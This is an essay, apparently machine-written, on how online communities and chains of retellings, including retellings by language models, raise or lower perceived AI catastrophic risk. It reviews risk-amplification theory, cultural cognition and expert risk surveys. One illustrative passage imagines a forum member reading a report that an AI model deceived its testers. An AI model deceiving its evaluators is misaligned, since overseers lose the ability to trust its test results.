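# How online communities amplify or attenuate perceived AI catastrophic risk

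## How a community can raise or lower the sense of a risk

AI catastrophic risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Nobody has lived through such a catastrophe, so people base their beliefs about it on arguments, forecasts and laboratory tests, and above all on how other people interpret them. Much of this discussion happens online, among groups that disagree sharply.

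Rationalist and effective-altruist forums, such as LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, carry long essays on how AI might escape human control, and many of their members rank this among the gravest dangers. Accelerationists, most visible on X, want companies to develop AI as fast as possible and regard most warnings as harmful. Critics focused on present harms object that talk of extinction distracts from discrimination, privacy and labour rights, a recurring complaint in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. General audiences belong to none of these camps and encounter the subject in news feeds, videos or jokes.

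Two lines of research try to explain how online communities change the sense of a risk. Research on the social amplification of risk tracks what happens to a message as it passes from person to person, while research on cultural cognition examines why the same message alarms one group but not another.

### From risk event to ripple

In the first account, *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) wanted to explain why hazards that technical experts rate as minor sometimes set off enormous public reactions. Their main example was the reactor accident at Three Mile Island. They also considered why Americans took little interest in indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt, even though all three were well-documented causes of death.

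People and institutions can change how large a risk seems as they pass on and respond to information about it. Social amplification makes the risk seem larger, while attenuation makes it seem smaller or drop out of attention. Attenuation is not a pathology, since, as Kasperson and colleagues remark, nobody could get through a day while attending to every hazard in it.

The process starts with a risk event, which can be an accident, a report of exposure, the discovery of a leak or anything else that sends out signals about the hazard. This breadth matters for AI because the events so far are mostly things like a test result, an open letter or a researcher's resignation. The paper argues that when people lack direct experience of a hazard, the flow of information becomes a major cause of amplification.

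A signal carries several kinds of meaning. Suppose a post reports that the median AI researcher puts the risk of extinction at 5%. Beyond this factual content, the reader may infer that the danger is serious, and may judge it against a standard ("nobody would board a plane at those odds"). A picture of a red-eyed robot would add a symbol. Kasperson and colleagues suspect that adding or deleting symbols is the single most powerful way to amplify or attenuate a message.

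Signals travel through amplification stations, which are people, groups or institutions that receive a message about a risk, alter it and pass it on. The 1988 list includes the scientist who assesses the risk, the agency that manages it, the news media, activist organisations, opinion leaders and networks of friends. Each station can change the message twice, first when interpreting it and again when rewording it for its own audience.

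Inside a station, the authors hypothesise seven steps. Here they are for an imaginary forum member who comes across a report that an AI model deceived its testers:

1. Filtering: the member stops at this post and scrolls past forty others.
2. Decoding: the member works out what the post asserts, about which model, on whose authority.
3. Processing: the member draws an inference, usually by a mental shortcut, such as treating a vivid example as a likely one.
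4. Attaching values: the member decides what the report implies for policy, perhaps that the company is reckless, perhaps that its testers did their job.
5. Checking with the group: the member reads the replies to see how trusted people took it.
6. Forming an intention: the member resolves to tolerate the risk, or to act against it or against whoever manages it.
7. Acting: the member reposts, signs a petition, cancels a subscription or moves on.

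A community has most of its influence at the fifth step. People check their impressions of a risk against those of friends and colleagues, who tend to share a general outlook and so can raise or lower their sense of it. Kasperson and colleagues expected a group's view of a risk to become part of its wider values and then be hard to change with conflicting information. They also acknowledged that researchers knew relatively little about these informal networks. In 1988, neighbors and coworkers had these conversations in person and left no record of them. Online forums keep a record, and they also blur the distinction Kasperson and colleagues drew between news media and personal networks, because the same feed carries both.

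The public response to a risk can have secondary effects, such as new laws, stigma, lost business or protest. In one of the paper's examples, Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. French rivals celebrated until worldwide consumption of the cheese, from every producer, fell by more than a quarter. Other people then perceive these effects and respond in turn, which is why the paper compares the process to ripples on a pond. These effects can also change the physical hazard. A frightened public may demand safeguards that make an accident less likely, or may cause an accident by blocking a road.

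How far an event's effects spread depends partly on what Kasperson and colleagues call its signal value, meaning what it seems to portend. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little wider disturbance because everyone understands trains, while a small mishap in an unfamiliar system suggests worse to come. Their table of events with potentially high signal value includes an official resigning on grounds of conscience, with the message that the managers are hiding the risks and can't be trusted. The resignation of an Anthropic researcher in September 2026 closely matches that example.

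### Four features of information that drive amplification

The authors name four attributes of information that may influence amplification, and each has an easy counterpart in AI.

The amount of coverage affects how serious a risk seems, whether or not the coverage is accurate. Repeated stories draw attention to one danger and away from others, and reassuring coverage may not cancel frightening coverage. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the resignation post of September 2026 drew more than 110 million views, which gave wide exposure to a debate previously limited to specialists.

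When experts disagree about a hazard, the public becomes less sure that anyone understands it, and concern is likely to rise among people who already fear it. Experts disagree a great deal about AI. When the research group AI Impacts published researchers' estimates of extinction risk, Scientific American ran an article accusing the survey of exaggeration. Readers looking for the odds found a dispute about whether the question was worth asking.

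Dramatization makes a danger easy to picture and remember. Kasperson and colleagues cite the "Thousands Dead!" headlines after Chernobyl. Scribner (2026) wrote an Axios article headlined *Here's how AI could kill us all*, followed in brackets by "if the worst fears come true". The bracketed text is a fair qualification, but readers may not remember it with the rest of the headline.

Symbolic meaning covers the associations a word or picture brings to mind, such as the mushroom clouds people associate with nuclear power. The illustration above Scribner's article shows an explosion in the shape of the AI symbol.

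The 1988 and AI examples illustrate plausible mechanisms, but none of them isolates a single feature and measures its effect, which would take an experiment.

### Why groups pick different dangers

Psychologists had already identified which qualities of a hazard frighten people. A dread risk is one that people see as uncontrollable, fatal, involuntary and catastrophic, and AI catastrophe has all of these qualities. Yet many people hear about it and are not worried. *The social amplification of risk*, a later article with the same main title as the 1988 paper, argues more generally that studies of individual psychology fail to explain why people attend to some characteristics of a risk and ignore others, and that they leave out how interpretations vary between social groups and cultures.

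In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that every society selects which dangers to worry about, because there are too many to worry about them all. In their view, people select in ways that support their preferred form of social life. Someone who distrusts big business and inequality will readily believe that industry is poisoning the river, because the belief puts blame where that person already thinks it belongs, while someone who values private enterprise has reason to doubt the same claim, because accepting it invites regulation.

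The legal scholar Dan Kahan and collaborators later made this idea measurable in surveys and experiments. Cultural cognition, as they call it, is the tendency to form beliefs about a risk that fit the values of one's own group. They propose that it works through identity-protective cognition, in which people resist evidence when accepting it would lower their standing in their group. This resistance makes practical sense, because one person's opinion about AI has almost no effect on whether AI kills anyone but can greatly affect what that person's friends think of them. An accelerationist who concedes that the warnings have merit can quickly lose standing, as can a regular on a safety-minded forum who says they are overblown.

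Amplification research describes the route a message takes, and cultural cognition offers a guess about whether each person or group that passes it on will raise or lower the sense of risk. But agreement about AI within a group is weak evidence that group identity shaped its members' views. They may have joined because they already agreed, or they may have read the same arguments and found them good. Separating these possibilities requires experiments that vary the group cue while holding the evidence fixed.

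### Objections to the amplification framework

Kasperson and colleagues compare the information system to a stereo receiver. The anthropologist Steve Rayner, in a commentary published alongside the paper, worried that this metaphor implies a passive audience and a true baseline risk, like the clean input that a bad amplifier distorts. Kasperson and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They write that transmission is more complex than the metaphor implies, because receivers judge a message together with its source and draw their own conclusions about both. They keep the metaphor as an aid to thinking, which is reasonable, though metaphors tend to influence even readers who have been told not to take them literally.

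A second complaint, that the framework predicts very little, seems better supported by the paper itself. Growing alarm after an event is classed as amplification and fading alarm as attenuation, so no outcome counts against the framework. Kasperson and colleagues call it a "fledgling conceptual framework" and leave open whether a theory built on it will ever forecast public responses. Breakwell's later defence, *Social amplification, social representations and identity processes* (2014), quotes the originators' 2003 description of the framework as an attempt to integrate findings from a fragmented field, and cites Rosa's judgement that it is the most comprehensive tool available for the study of risk. Comprehensiveness does not answer the complaint about prediction, and Breakwell brings in two further theories, on social representations and on identity, to explain why amplification happens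 at all.

Another criticism is that the framework tacitly sides with experts. Its opening puzzle concerns risks that are minor "as assessed by technical experts", so the public's reaction becomes what needs explaining. The sociologist Arie Rip, also writing in 1988, feared that the framework would direct attention to supposedly exaggerated risks. The paper contains a fair reply. It describes amplification as a possible corrective, through which society takes account of harms that a count of deaths leaves out, and it includes scientists in its list of stations. In one case from 1984, the filtering began inside the expert assessment. The US Environmental Protection Agency assessed the fumigant ethylene dibromide amid public anxiety about food and groundwater. It concentrated on those two routes of exposure, although it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source, so people heard about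 tainted food and water but not about exposure through the air.

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, cite an argument by Neri and Cozman that experts who take public positions can amplify the perceived risk of existential AI threats that rest on expert discourse rather than an actual disaster. If experts do amplify perceived risk, their estimates are an awkward baseline for judging whether a community raises or lowers it.

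### Amplified compared with what?

Kasperson and colleagues state that there is no "true" risk apart from a socially "distorted" one. Yet they also write of "underestimation", erroneous sources and gaps between expert and public assessments, and underestimation seems to require an actual risk to compare against. This tension is tolerable for radon because doctors can count cancers. No such count exists for AI catastrophe, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) accepts that no "objective" probability is available.

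Researchers can compare a community's view of a risk with expert estimates, the content of the message that started the discussion, or the community's own earlier view. Studies of amplification often use different comparisons, which can give conflicting results.

Expert estimates of AI catastrophic risk vary too widely to be an obvious baseline for judging whether a community raises or lowers the sense of that risk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) provides the largest body of directly comparable answers, from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports the answers to one version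 of the question, which asked for the probability that AI advances cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Among the 1,321 researchers who answered it, the median was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

A member of the public who answers 10% to that question gives twice the median estimate of the 1,321 experts, but more than a third less than their mean. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. Both averages are valid, but neither describes a consensus.

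More recent figures offer a wider range to choose from. Between May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the probability of such an event by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Some individual researchers' estimates are far higher. In *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving's estimate of about 50% for extinction, with no stated time horizon. Irving formerly worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Klainerman also cites a reported estimate of 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

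Here is how one public estimate of 10% fares against these figures:

| Expert figure | Value | A public estimate of 10% is |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 researchers, median (Kauk) | 5% | amplified, twice as high |
| 2023 researchers, mean (Kauk) | 16.2% | attenuated, about three-fifths as high |
| 2026 panel, slow progress, by 2100 (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2% | amplified, five times as high |
| 2026 panel, rapid progress, by 2100 (Forecasting Research Institute) | 10% | neither |
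| Irving's personal estimate (Klainerman) | about 50% | attenuated, one-fifth as high |

The rows do not all measure the same event. Deaths of a tenth of humanity, extinction and permanent disempowerment are different outcomes, and people who share estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of doom, online seldom say which they mean. As a result, a careless comparison can make a change of definition look like amplification.

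The same difficulty arises with real audiences. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer before the talks at a public event at Harvard was in the 40–60% band, compared with the researchers' 5% on a similar question. By that comparison the audience had amplified the risk roughly tenfold, but compared with Irving's figure it had not amplified the risk at all. The audience had chosen to attend, the question differed slightly, and AI had advanced for more than two years since the researchers answered, so the gap is weak evidence of how any community affected anyone's beliefs.

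Whether experts or the public appear more worried about AI depends on the question. Brauner and colleagues had 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public rate short scenarios drawn from a set of 71, and the experts perceived lower risks. But the public gave a lower estimate than the experts when the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median estimate was 35% among the public, 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. These results need not contradict each other, because how risky something feels is a different measurement from how probable it is. The experts in Brauner and colleagues' survey also thought the scenarios more likely to come about than the public did, but rated them as less risky and more useful.

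Broader definitions of catastrophe also raise the estimates. Experts consulted for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged that 18 of 24 areas of AI risk carry at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years, but those areas include false information and the concentration of power. Respondents may also say little about extinction if a survey doesn't ask them how likely it is. When researchers at the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation asked more than 4,000 AI researchers the open question "What worries you most about AI?", they reported "a very different story" from the popular image of a field fixated on existential threat. Those answers are evidence of salience, or how much an issue is on people's minds. A researcher can put extinction at 5% and still worry more, day to day, about surveillance. Policy preferences don't closely match either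 measure. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

Amplification and attenuation are easier to judge against the original message than against the real risk, because the comparison doesn't require knowing the real risk. Grace and colleagues, for example, found that 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. A post that turns this into "half of AI researchers think there's a 10% chance AI kills everyone" reports only the top of the range and replaces "outcomes as bad as extinction" with extinction alone. Anyone can check both changes against the source, but the comparison can't show whether the changes made readers' beliefs worse. If the original message was alarmist, a retelling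 that tones it down counts as attenuation and may be an improvement.

Chatbots are a new and unusual kind of station in this sense. Kauk put the researchers' question, word for word, to 241 large language models and got a median answer of 10.0%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. Since 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by how developers train the models. Someone who asks a chatbot about the risk therefore gets a figure above the researchers' median and below their mean, but doesn't see most of the researchers' disagreement. Whether that alarms or calms a person probably depends on what they believed before.

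Comparing a community with its own earlier level requires neither expert estimates nor source texts, only asking the same people the same question twice. If the Harvard audience's estimate had fallen from 50% to 30%, the change would count as attenuation, even though 30% is still six times the researchers' median. The weakness of this standard is that events between the two measurements can also change the estimate. By the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, an expert who switches from expecting slow progress to expecting rapid progress should raise the estimate for 2100 about fivefold. If a forum's members made the same switch after a year of striking AI results, their estimates would rise fivefold too, and a researcher with only the before and after numbers could not tell whether the members had alarmed each other or reacted to the news.

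Some low expert forecasts also depend partly on the assumption that people will become alarmed in time to prevent a catastrophe. Some of the institute's forecasters doubted that a catastrophe would reach the threshold of killing a tenth of humanity because they expected smaller disasters to trigger protective rules first.

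## Experiments on how a warning changes as people pass it on

In laboratory experiments, researchers can compare retellings of a warning with the original. In a transmission chain, a researcher gives a text to one person, who passes the message to a second, and so on, as in the children's game of telephone. Normally only the first person sees the original. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett pioneered the method in the 1930s with a Native American story, which his British participants gradually reshaped to fit their own culture.

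Each participant acts as a small amplification station. The researchers have every version of the message, so they can count what each person dropped, added or changed, and see whether the message became more alarming as it was passed on.

### Facts fade faster than alarm

In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) were the first to use such chains to study a risk. They chose triclosan, an antibacterial agent that has disputed side effects and that almost none of their participants had heard of. They ran 15 chains of up to ten people. In each chain, the first person spent 18 minutes reading six articles from the first page of Google results, then discussed triclosan with the second person for as long as they liked. The second person then talked to the third, and so on.

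The researchers transcribed the conversations, tracked 61 pieces of information in them, and marked each of the speaker's sentences as positive, negative or neutral about triclosan.

In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information, of which 13 reached the next conversation and three reached the end, all distorted. Participants added seven new pieces, two of which lasted. Across all the chains, losses were heaviest at the first two positions. After that, each piece had about a one in five chance of disappearing at each step. The chains also became less alike, with one group dwelling on Greenpeace protests by the end and another on breast-feeding. On average, 53% of the information in one chain was missing from another at the first position, and 87% by the tenth.

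Negative statements lasted longer than positive ones. Moussaïd and colleagues fitted curves to their counts, which showed the tenth speaker making about 24% as many negative statements as the first, but only about 11% as many positive ones. Because people dropped the reassurance faster, a message could become more alarming on balance without anyone adding anything alarming. Chains of written stories also favour negative information, according to the review article *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*.

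Participants who thought triclosan more dangerous tended to keep the negative statements and drop the positive ones, while those who thought it safer tended to do the reverse. The correlation was modest, at 0.25, and the researchers measured opinions after the conversations, so the opinions may partly reflect what people had just heard. Popovic, Bentele and colleagues (2020), in *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, avoided this problem by first asking 141 people how concerned they were about triclosan. They then gave everyone the same six articles and had each person write a message informing someone else. Those who were more concerned beforehand tended to write more negative messages, with a correlation of 0.29. This effect is still small for one person, but it can recur each time someone passes the message on.

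Popovic and colleagues also coded the articles and found them 36% negative, 9% positive and 55% neutral. The 2015 chains therefore started from something close to a warning, so they aren't evidence that people turn balanced information into alarm. In the 2020 control group, the messages were 43% negative and 13% positive. The neutral share shrank, but the balance between negative and positive hardly changed. The other participants, who had just given a speech and done mental arithmetic in front of two expressionless interviewers, wrote less negative messages. Their own concern rose by 11 points out of 100 after they read the articles, compared with 23 points in the control group. A stressful experience unrelated to a hazard can apparently attenuate the perceived risk.

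Hearing the message also changed the listener's own view. Moussaïd and colleagues estimated that people moved about 45% of the way from their earlier view towards the slant of what they heard. A listener who starts at 0.3 on a danger scale from 0 to 1 and hears a message that is 0.8 negative would move to about 0.53. This estimate is probably somewhat high, because the earlier view appears on both sides of the calculation, so any error in measuring it makes people seem easier to sway than they are. Popovic and colleagues got 43% for their control group using group averages, which are much less affected by that error, though their participants were reacting to articles rather than to another person.

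These two effects form a loop, since the message shifts the listener, who then reshapes the message. In computer simulations, Moussaïd and colleagues passed a neutral message, with ten positive and ten negative statements, along a chain of people who were all already worried. The message soon came to match the group's view, and in the long run it had no influence on anyone's opinion. Like-minded chains amplified more strongly than mixed ones. Even a neutral message in a neutral group could drift to either extreme, because the loop amplified small random changes early on. The chains of real people were too mixed and too noisy to test any of this directly, so the prediction about like-minded groups, which matters most for online communities, comes from the model.

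### Whether dread makes it worse

AI catastrophe is a dread risk, unlike triclosan. In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) compared nuclear energy with food additives to test whether dread increases amplification. They recruited 154 people for 14 chains, seven on each topic, and had them write messages online. This time the source articles were balanced, with 21 positive and 21 negative statements on each topic. Every chain forked at the sixth position. On one branch the sixth person saw the original articles as well as the latest message, and on the other only the message. Both branches continued to the eighth position.

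Of the statements that took a side, 74% were negative in the nuclear chains and 65% in the food additive chains. The negative share rose significantly along the chain for nuclear energy but not for food additives. Jagiello and Hills conclude that dreaded topics become negative faster, but their direct test found no significant difference between the two rates of increase (p = 0.62). With seven chains per topic, they could easily have missed a real difference. The evidence is stronger that the nuclear messages were more negative overall.

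Participants were also no less accurate about nuclear energy, the more dreaded topic. At each handover they distorted 43% of the statements about nuclear energy and 46% of those about food additives, and they dropped statements at similar rates. Perceived danger rose by about 13 points out of 100 on average, with no significant difference between the topics.

Using one topic to stand for dread and another for its absence is also a problem, because people have already heard decades of argument about nuclear power and much less about emulsifiers. A cleaner test would keep a story fixed and change one detail. *From Storytelling to Facebook* used this method to vary negative, disgusting and threatening content in three-person chains with 1,080 participants. Jagiello and Hills themselves suggest using invented hazards.

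An article with equal numbers of positive and negative statements isn't necessarily balanced, either. The nuclear articles included the taxes that an average plant pays and the relocation of more than 100,000 people after Chernobyl. A sensible person with room for only one of these would probably mention the relocation. So a message that becomes 74% negative hasn't necessarily become less reasonable.

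Bringing the articles back into the chain made messages more accurate but not significantly less negative. At the sixth position, people who read the articles along with the latest message distorted 20% of statements, against 61% on the branch without the articles, and they added many more statements that the previous message had lacked. In the nuclear chains, negativity on both branches stayed well above the first person's level. Someone who posts a link to the original paper under an alarming thread might therefore correct the details without changing the mood. However, the nuclear comparison rests on seven messages per branch, so a moderate correction could have gone undetected. The University of Warwick's press release left out these caveats, reporting "virtually no effect" and quoting Hills as saying that "Society is an amplifier for risk".

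### A worked example of slant settling down

Jagiello and Hills also fitted an equation to the messages from all the chains. It uses the negative share of the message a person received, their initial view of the risk, and their self-rated knowledge of the topic to predict the negative share of the message they pass on. All four variables range from 0 to 1.

Share passed on = 0.381 + 0.565 × share received + 0.188 × initial risk − 0.362 × knowledge

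In this example, a message that is half negative (0.5) passes along a chain of people whose initial view of the risk is also 0.5. They all rate their knowledge at 0.2, which on the questionnaire means having read about one article. The negative share of the first retelling is 0.381 + 0.283 + 0.094 − 0.072, or about 0.69. Using that result as the share the next person receives gives 0.79, and later retellings are calculated the same way. The second column of figures uses a knowledge rating of 0.6, close to the highest any participant gave.

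| Retelling | Negative share, knowledge 0.2 | Negative share, knowledge 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Settles at | 0.93 | 0.59 |

The numbers settle because each retelling keeps only 0.565 of any difference in what people received, so about 1% of it remains after eight retellings. Two messages that began at 0.2 and 0.8 would end up less than 0.01 apart. According to this equation, where a message ends up depends almost entirely on the people in the chain. If everyone has knowledge of 0.6, for instance, the same article would settle at 0.77 (mostly a warning) in a chain of people who begin very worried (0.9), and at 0.42 (mostly reassurance) in a chain of people who begin unworried (0.1).

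Real chains would be much messier, since the equation accounts for less than half of the variation between messages. The effect of knowledge was significant for food additives and for the two topics pooled, but not for nuclear energy alone (p = 0.099). With the equation for nuclear energy, the two columns settle at about 0.90 and 0.70, but the gap between them could be due to chance. The researchers also didn't assign people their knowledge, so people who study physics may pass on more positive messages about reactors because they already liked reactors.

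So these experiments give little reason to hope that better-informed people would calm discussion of a dreaded risk such as AI catastrophe. Some of the highest estimates of that risk come from people who have worked at the leading AI laboratories.

### What a chain leaves out

In a chain experiment, each participant receives one message, has to retell it, and doesn't choose who receives it next. On a forum or X, most people who see a warning do nothing with it. Those who respond can choose a sympathetic audience, and they can repost the text word for word, which preserves all of its content. Ranking algorithms then determine which versions reach many people, and only records from real platforms can show which ones do.

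Replies also affect how a warning changes online. Someone can point out under a post that the figure is wrong, and the author can correct it or stand by it. The triclosan pairs could question each other, but participants in the written chains could not.

The largest omission in these experiments, for cultural cognition, is group identity. The participants were mostly students or strangers with no shared group to please, and their friends wouldn't have thought less of them for being unworried about triclosan. People in a chain hardly ever check what their group thinks. None of the chains concerned AI.

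Of these omissions, exact copying and a link to the source should slow distortion, while an audience that rewards alarm or scorn should speed it up. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the triclosan study's one-in-five loss rate to an online thread.

### Language models as links

More recent experiments replace the people with language models. Similar chains may now occur outside experiments, when one model summarizes a news report and another rewrites the summary before a person reads it.

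In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) took the stories from five experiments with people and asked an early version of ChatGPT to shorten each one, then repeatedly shorten its own summary. Like the human participants, ChatGPT kept more negative events than positive ones. Given a report on an invented running shoe, it tended to keep statements about injury and drop neutral ones about how the shoe works. Most of the change came in the first round, so a single summary may be enough to shift a text's emphasis towards threats.

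Over longer chains, repeated rewriting can bring texts that start out different to similar levels of a property. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) found these levels, called "attractors", for properties including toxicity and positivity, with a stronger pull on toxicity than on length.

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran chains of 100 links with Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. Of 26 details in a news story about library renovations, 34% survived, and most of the losses came within the first 20 links. Hedges were among the first things to disappear. But the model did not always make text sound more certain. In a second test, ten texts about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to dogmatic, all converged on a moderate level of confidence. If the same held for AI risk, a tentative post and a post declaring that everyone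 will die would end up sounding about equally confident.

The model also toned down strong emotion. In one test, the researchers used social media posts about a change of job, some of them written to sound anxious. After 100 links, 96% of the anxious posts were still recognisably anxious. When the researchers then asked the model to share the message with a human reader, that figure fell to 27%, and 55% of the posts became hopeful. The human chains, by contrast, had made messages more negative.

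The contrast with the 2023 result could come from the model, the stories or the instructions. Acerbi and Stubbersfield asked for a shorter version, while Ghafouri and Ferrara asked for "the important parts". Instructions are a known concern in such experiments. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) describes a rerun of another telephone game with and without the original request to be as accurate as possible, because such a request may itself inflate how much survives. How a model relays a worried post about a new job is also weak evidence of how it would relay a warning of extinction.

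Ghafouri and Ferrara also showed the results to people, who rated the text that had been through the chain as more credible and polished than the original but remembered fewer of the facts.

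## Experiments on group identity and belief about risk

Experiments on cultural cognition start by measuring people's values. On one scale, which runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism, participants rate statements such as whether society needs to reduce inequality dramatically. Another runs from individualism to communitarianism and includes items such as "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives". The researchers then randomly assign participants different things to read.

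The theory predicts that disagreement about technology will be sharpest between hierarchical individualists, who tend to play down industrial risks, and egalitarian communitarians, who tend to believe the risks are real.

### Two paragraphs about nanotechnology

In late 2006, more than 80% of Americans had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. Among those who had heard more, 81% thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of everyone else. Many commentators concluded that people would view the technology more favorably as they learned about it. *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) tested this prediction on 1,862 American adults. About 1,500 read only a short neutral definition. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph about benefits, such as stain-resistant clothing and new medical treatments, and one about risks,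 such as harm from breathing in the particles. Everyone then rated nanotechnology on a four-point scale from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks).

| Average rating | Definition only | With balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |

*Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (Nature Nanotechnology, 2009) found that the information did not change the overall average but made the two types' views diverge. The study is often cited as proof that facts polarise people.

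However, each type moved by only 0.16, about a twentieth of the length of the scale, and even the informed egalitarian communitarians leaned slightly towards benefits (the midpoint is 2.5). The informed group averaged fewer than 90 people per type. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which check for a difference only in the predicted direction and so make statistical significance easier to reach.

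Their explanation of the poll results is more convincing. People familiar with nanotechnology were also less worried about mad cow disease, private gun ownership and the internet. Reading about nanotechnology can't have reassured them about mad cow disease, so something else about them probably explains both their interest and their optimism.

### Who counts as an expert

Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, asked roughly 1,500 American adults to judge whether a fictional scientist was a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert. The scientist had excellent credentials, including a doctorate and a post at leading universities. The researchers varied only the position the scientist took on climate change, nuclear waste or concealed handguns.

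When the scientist called climate change an established danger, hierarchical individualists were over 70 percentage points less likely than egalitarian communitarians to accept the scientist as an expert. When the scientist called the evidence unsettled, egalitarian communitarians were over 50 points less likely than hierarchical individualists to do so. These differences are much larger than those for nanotechnology, perhaps because Americans had been arguing about climate change for decades.

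If people pick their experts this way, two communities can both sincerely claim to follow the experts on AI without ever agreeing on who they are. But participants could have given these answers without wanting to please a group. Someone who is confident that the climate is warming has a reason to think less of a scientist who doubts it, just as most patients would think less of a doctor who recommended smoking. Hearing about a consensus also doesn't seem to drive people apart. Experiments that simply tell people how many climate scientists agree have mostly failed to produce the polarisation that the thesis led critics to expect.

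### Tying a virus to a political quarrel

Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues (2017), in *Culturally Antagonistic Memes and the Zika Virus*, set out to explain why clashing values divide people over so few hazards. Americans don't quarrel about medical X-rays or high-voltage power lines. By 2017, no sizeable group of them objected to nanotechnology in consumer products either, although the earlier paper had warned that it could become divisive, as nuclear power had.

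They argue that people normally learn from their own group whom to believe, and that this works well. A group that kept misleading its members about dangers wouldn't last long, so different groups mostly arrive at the same correct beliefs. This stops working well when advocates attach a risk to "culturally antagonistic memes", inflammatory arguments that members of one group use to stigmatise another, because a position on the risk then becomes a sign of loyalty to one's group.

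Zika suited a test because Americans' views of the virus hardly varied with politics or religion in the spring of 2016, though campaigners on climate change and immigration had begun to use it in their arguments. The researchers gave each of 2,400 American adults one of three news stories, all with the same true information about birth defects and official advice on sex and pregnancy. One story added nothing else, one opened with an environmental group's warning that global warming could spread the virus, and one opened with an anti-immigration group's warning that immigrants could. Participants then rated how risky Zika was and how worried they were that it would reach their area. The researchers combined these answers into a scale of concern, measured in standard deviations.

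With the plain story, egalitarian communitarians scored 0.25 and hierarchical individualists −0.20, so the two groups already differed by 0.45. The global warming story, which tied the virus to climate change, widened the gap to 0.75. All of the widening came from hierarchical individualists, who became less worried, while egalitarian communitarians were as worried as with the plain story.

The immigration story reversed the order of the two groups. Hierarchical individualists scored 0.65 higher than they had with the global warming story, and egalitarian communitarians scored 0.31 lower. This reversal is the strongest result in the experiment, because a fixed difference in how nervous the two types are about viruses couldn't produce it. The widening of the gap from 0.45 to 0.75 is weaker evidence, since it is not much bigger than the margins of error, which are about 0.2 on each gap.

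The framing also affected beliefs about matters the stories had not tied to politics. Participants with above-average scientific understanding were 27 percentage points more likely to accept a false statement that Europe had a Zika outbreak when fear of Zika suited their political side than when it didn't. They were also 21 points more likely to accept that infected people always notice symptoms soon, a belief that could lead someone to infect a partner. Among those with average understanding, both effects were 3 or 4 points, within the margin of error.

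Other results fit the theory less well. The stories had no effect on support for policies against Zika. Kahan and colleagues point out that most participants already strongly favoured such policies, leaving little room for change, and that one news story is limited exposure. The pattern also disappeared when they sorted people by left–right politics instead of cultural values. They take this as evidence that participants weren't simply copying their party's allies. It also means the result may not carry over to Democrats and Republicans arguing about AI.

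### The identity-protective argument

Kahan and collaborators argue that siding with the group is sensible for each person, even when the results are terrible for everyone. The argument has three steps:

1. One person's belief about a risk to society has almost no effect on that risk.
2. The same belief can greatly affect what the people around them think of them.
3. So a person gains by believing what their group believes, whether or not it is true.

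For most people who discuss AI catastrophe, what one person believes plausibly makes almost no difference to whether it happens. A voter or an anonymous poster has no detectable influence. But the belief of a researcher deciding whether to continue a dangerous project, or of a legislator with a deciding vote, does matter, and some of these people read the same forums as everyone else.

Zika is also a slightly odd example for the theory, because a mistaken belief about symptoms could harm the believer's own family. If people distort their beliefs even then, they can't be calculating how much each belief matters. The paper argues that people form habits of mind that protect their identity, and presumably those habits persist when the stakes are personal. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, since the habits could then appear in any situation.

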